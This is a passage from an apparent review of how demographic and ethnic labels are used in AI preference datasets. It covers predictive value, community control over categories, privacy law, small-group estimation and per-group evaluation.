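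In a survey of American political opinions, demographics predicted answers better than the profiles did because the demographic data included political affiliation. Even there, four groups based on profiles predicted answers better than ideology alone. One group was almost entirely conservative, although the method had no access to stated ideology. Across the datasets, combining profiles with demographics generally gave the best predictions, so the demographic labels were not always redundant.

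These results seem to conflict with Saakyan and colleagues' finding that cultural zones help to predict safety ratings. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, offer a statistical explanation. They divide a judgment into three parts:

judgment = general view of the text + effect of the rater's demographics + individual remainder.

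A demographic label that barely helps predict one rater can still be useful for predicting a group's average, because the individual differences that demographics can't predict mostly cancel out when researchers average many people. Suppose these differences have a variance of 0.2, and ignoring demographics adds 0.01 to the squared error of a prediction. For one person, using demographics reduces the error from 0.21 to 0.20, or by 5%. For the average of 50 people in the group, individual differences contribute only 0.2 ÷ 50 = 0.004, so using demographics reduces the error from 0.014 to 0.004, or by 71%.

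In the three datasets that Wang and colleagues studied, no single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people rated the same text. Consistent with their explanation, adding demographics made little difference to the models' estimates for individuals but improved their estimates for groups and whole populations. Part of this improvement may arise simply because varied profiles produce a mixture of yes and no answers, which gives a less extreme average. That would also explain why demographics improved the models' estimates of the general view, which shouldn't depend on who the rater is.

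### Letting communities define and correct the categories

Recording individual histories leaves open who decides what a group is called and who belongs to it. Tribes in the north-western United States have taken over part of this work for health records. The Northwest Portland Area Indian Health Board, an organisation of the region's 43 federally recognised tribes, maintains a registry of Native patients and uses it to correct race in state records of cancer and deaths. The registry relies mainly on clinics for Native patients, so it can miss people who never used them.

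In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, asked Māori speakers to read phrases aloud and collected more than 300 hours of labelled speech in ten days. It used the recordings to build speech recognition software, and it decides who else may use them based on whether the use would benefit Māori. The CARE Principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, call for Indigenous peoples to have this kind of authority over data about them.

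Letting a community decide who belongs to it can also exclude people. In 2007, voters in the Cherokee Nation removed citizenship from most descendants of people whom Cherokees had enslaved. A federal court ruled in 2017 that an 1866 treaty gave the descendants a right to citizenship. A dataset that used the tribe's list of citizens in 2010 would have left out people who considered themselves Cherokee and were legally entitled to citizenship. Recording each person's own description alongside the community's category would at least make such disputes visible.

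For a preference dataset, a community organisation could write the list of categories, check how researchers had coded people's descriptions, and request corrections in later versions. In PRISM and Community Alignment, researchers made these decisions, although PRISM's participants could describe themselves freely. This approach seems most practical for a dataset about one people or language. A worldwide project like PRISM, with 264 different descriptions of ethnicity, would need to find many organisations, and some groups have none that could speak for them.

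People can correct their own records more easily if they can read them. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people edit the written profiles that a model infers about them. Kavitha could delete a sentence saying that she puts family first, but she could hardly correct a list of learned weights. Participants in *PRISM-X* also rated methods that relied on what they had deliberately said or rated as more acceptable (an average of 74 out of 100) than methods that inferred their preferences from demographics, chat history or psychological traits (53).

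### Privacy, law and small groups

A detailed record makes a rater easier to identify. Two PRISM participants were born in Sri Lanka, so adding "lives in France" and "Tamil from Jaffna" to a record like Kavitha's would probably single her out. Saakyan and colleagues warn that this risk grows as researchers collect more information about raters. Researchers can publish broad categories and share the full records only under an agreement, but this makes the labels harder for outsiders to check.

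Removing the labels does not remove all the demographic information. *ExpertIVS* (2026) tested whether a language model could infer people's demographic traits from written accounts of their values. The model recovered only 39.5% to 59.2% of the traits on average, depending on the country, but country was the easiest trait to recover, and the model got it right every time for Germany.

Some methods also avoid the need to know which choices came from the same person. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses several reward functions, and no demographic labels, to represent disagreement among raters. If 30% of raters prefer one response to another, reward functions with 30% of the total weight should score it higher. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) use anonymous choices to learn the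 main ways in which people's preferences differ, then ask a new user a few questions to find where that person falls on each. They tested this on simulated control tasks, and it may not work as well for chatbots.

The law can prevent researchers from collecting ethnic labels or restrict how they use them. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data on racial or ethnic origin, religion or political opinions unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or research with safeguards. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the prohibition also covers data that reveal such traits indirectly, so inferring ethnicity from names does not avoid it. French law sets further limits, which led Community Alignment to record immigration status. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data to detect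 and correct bias, but only under strict conditions and if other data would not be enough.

Finer categories also leave fewer people in each group. Saakyan and colleagues recommend multilevel models, which estimate differences between items, raters and groups together. Such models often use partial pooling, which moves a small group's result towards the overall average. In a simple version,

estimate = (n × group average + k × overall average) ÷ (n + k),

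where n is the group's size and k sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose 10 of 14 Middle Eastern raters prefer response X, compared with half of all raters. With k = 20, the estimate for the group falls from 71% to 59%. If 100 of 140 preferred X, it would fall only to 69%. The method protects against chance results in small groups, but if the 14 really do differ from everyone else, it hides part of the difference.

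### Checking results by group

Without group labels, a developer can't tell whether a system serves one group badly. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example with two equally large groups. In the first group, 80% of people choose option A, and in the second, 20% do. A model predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second. Its overall prediction of 50% is correct, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

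For methods that learn from individuals, average accuracy can also hide poor accuracy for a small group. LoRe's 71% accuracy for new people is consistent with 73% for nine-tenths of them and 53% for the rest. Such a gap could easily arise if a small group has preferences that few others share, because the shared rewards would mostly reflect the tastes of larger groups. Bose and colleagues did not report accuracy by country or ethnicity.

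Wu and Bodhwani consider demographic labels easiest to defend when they are used to define whom a system should represent and to check how well it represents them. Sorensen and colleagues also support collecting demographics to look for disparities, though they prefer other ways of predicting a person's judgments. A developer could follow this advice by training on individual choices and keeping demographic labels only for a separate group of volunteers who test the system. This would reduce the amount of sensitive data, but the volunteers might not be typical of their groups.

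Label errors would still distort such a test. In the LoRe example, if 5% of each group had the other group's label, a developer who did not correct for these errors would measure a gap of about 13 points instead of 20.
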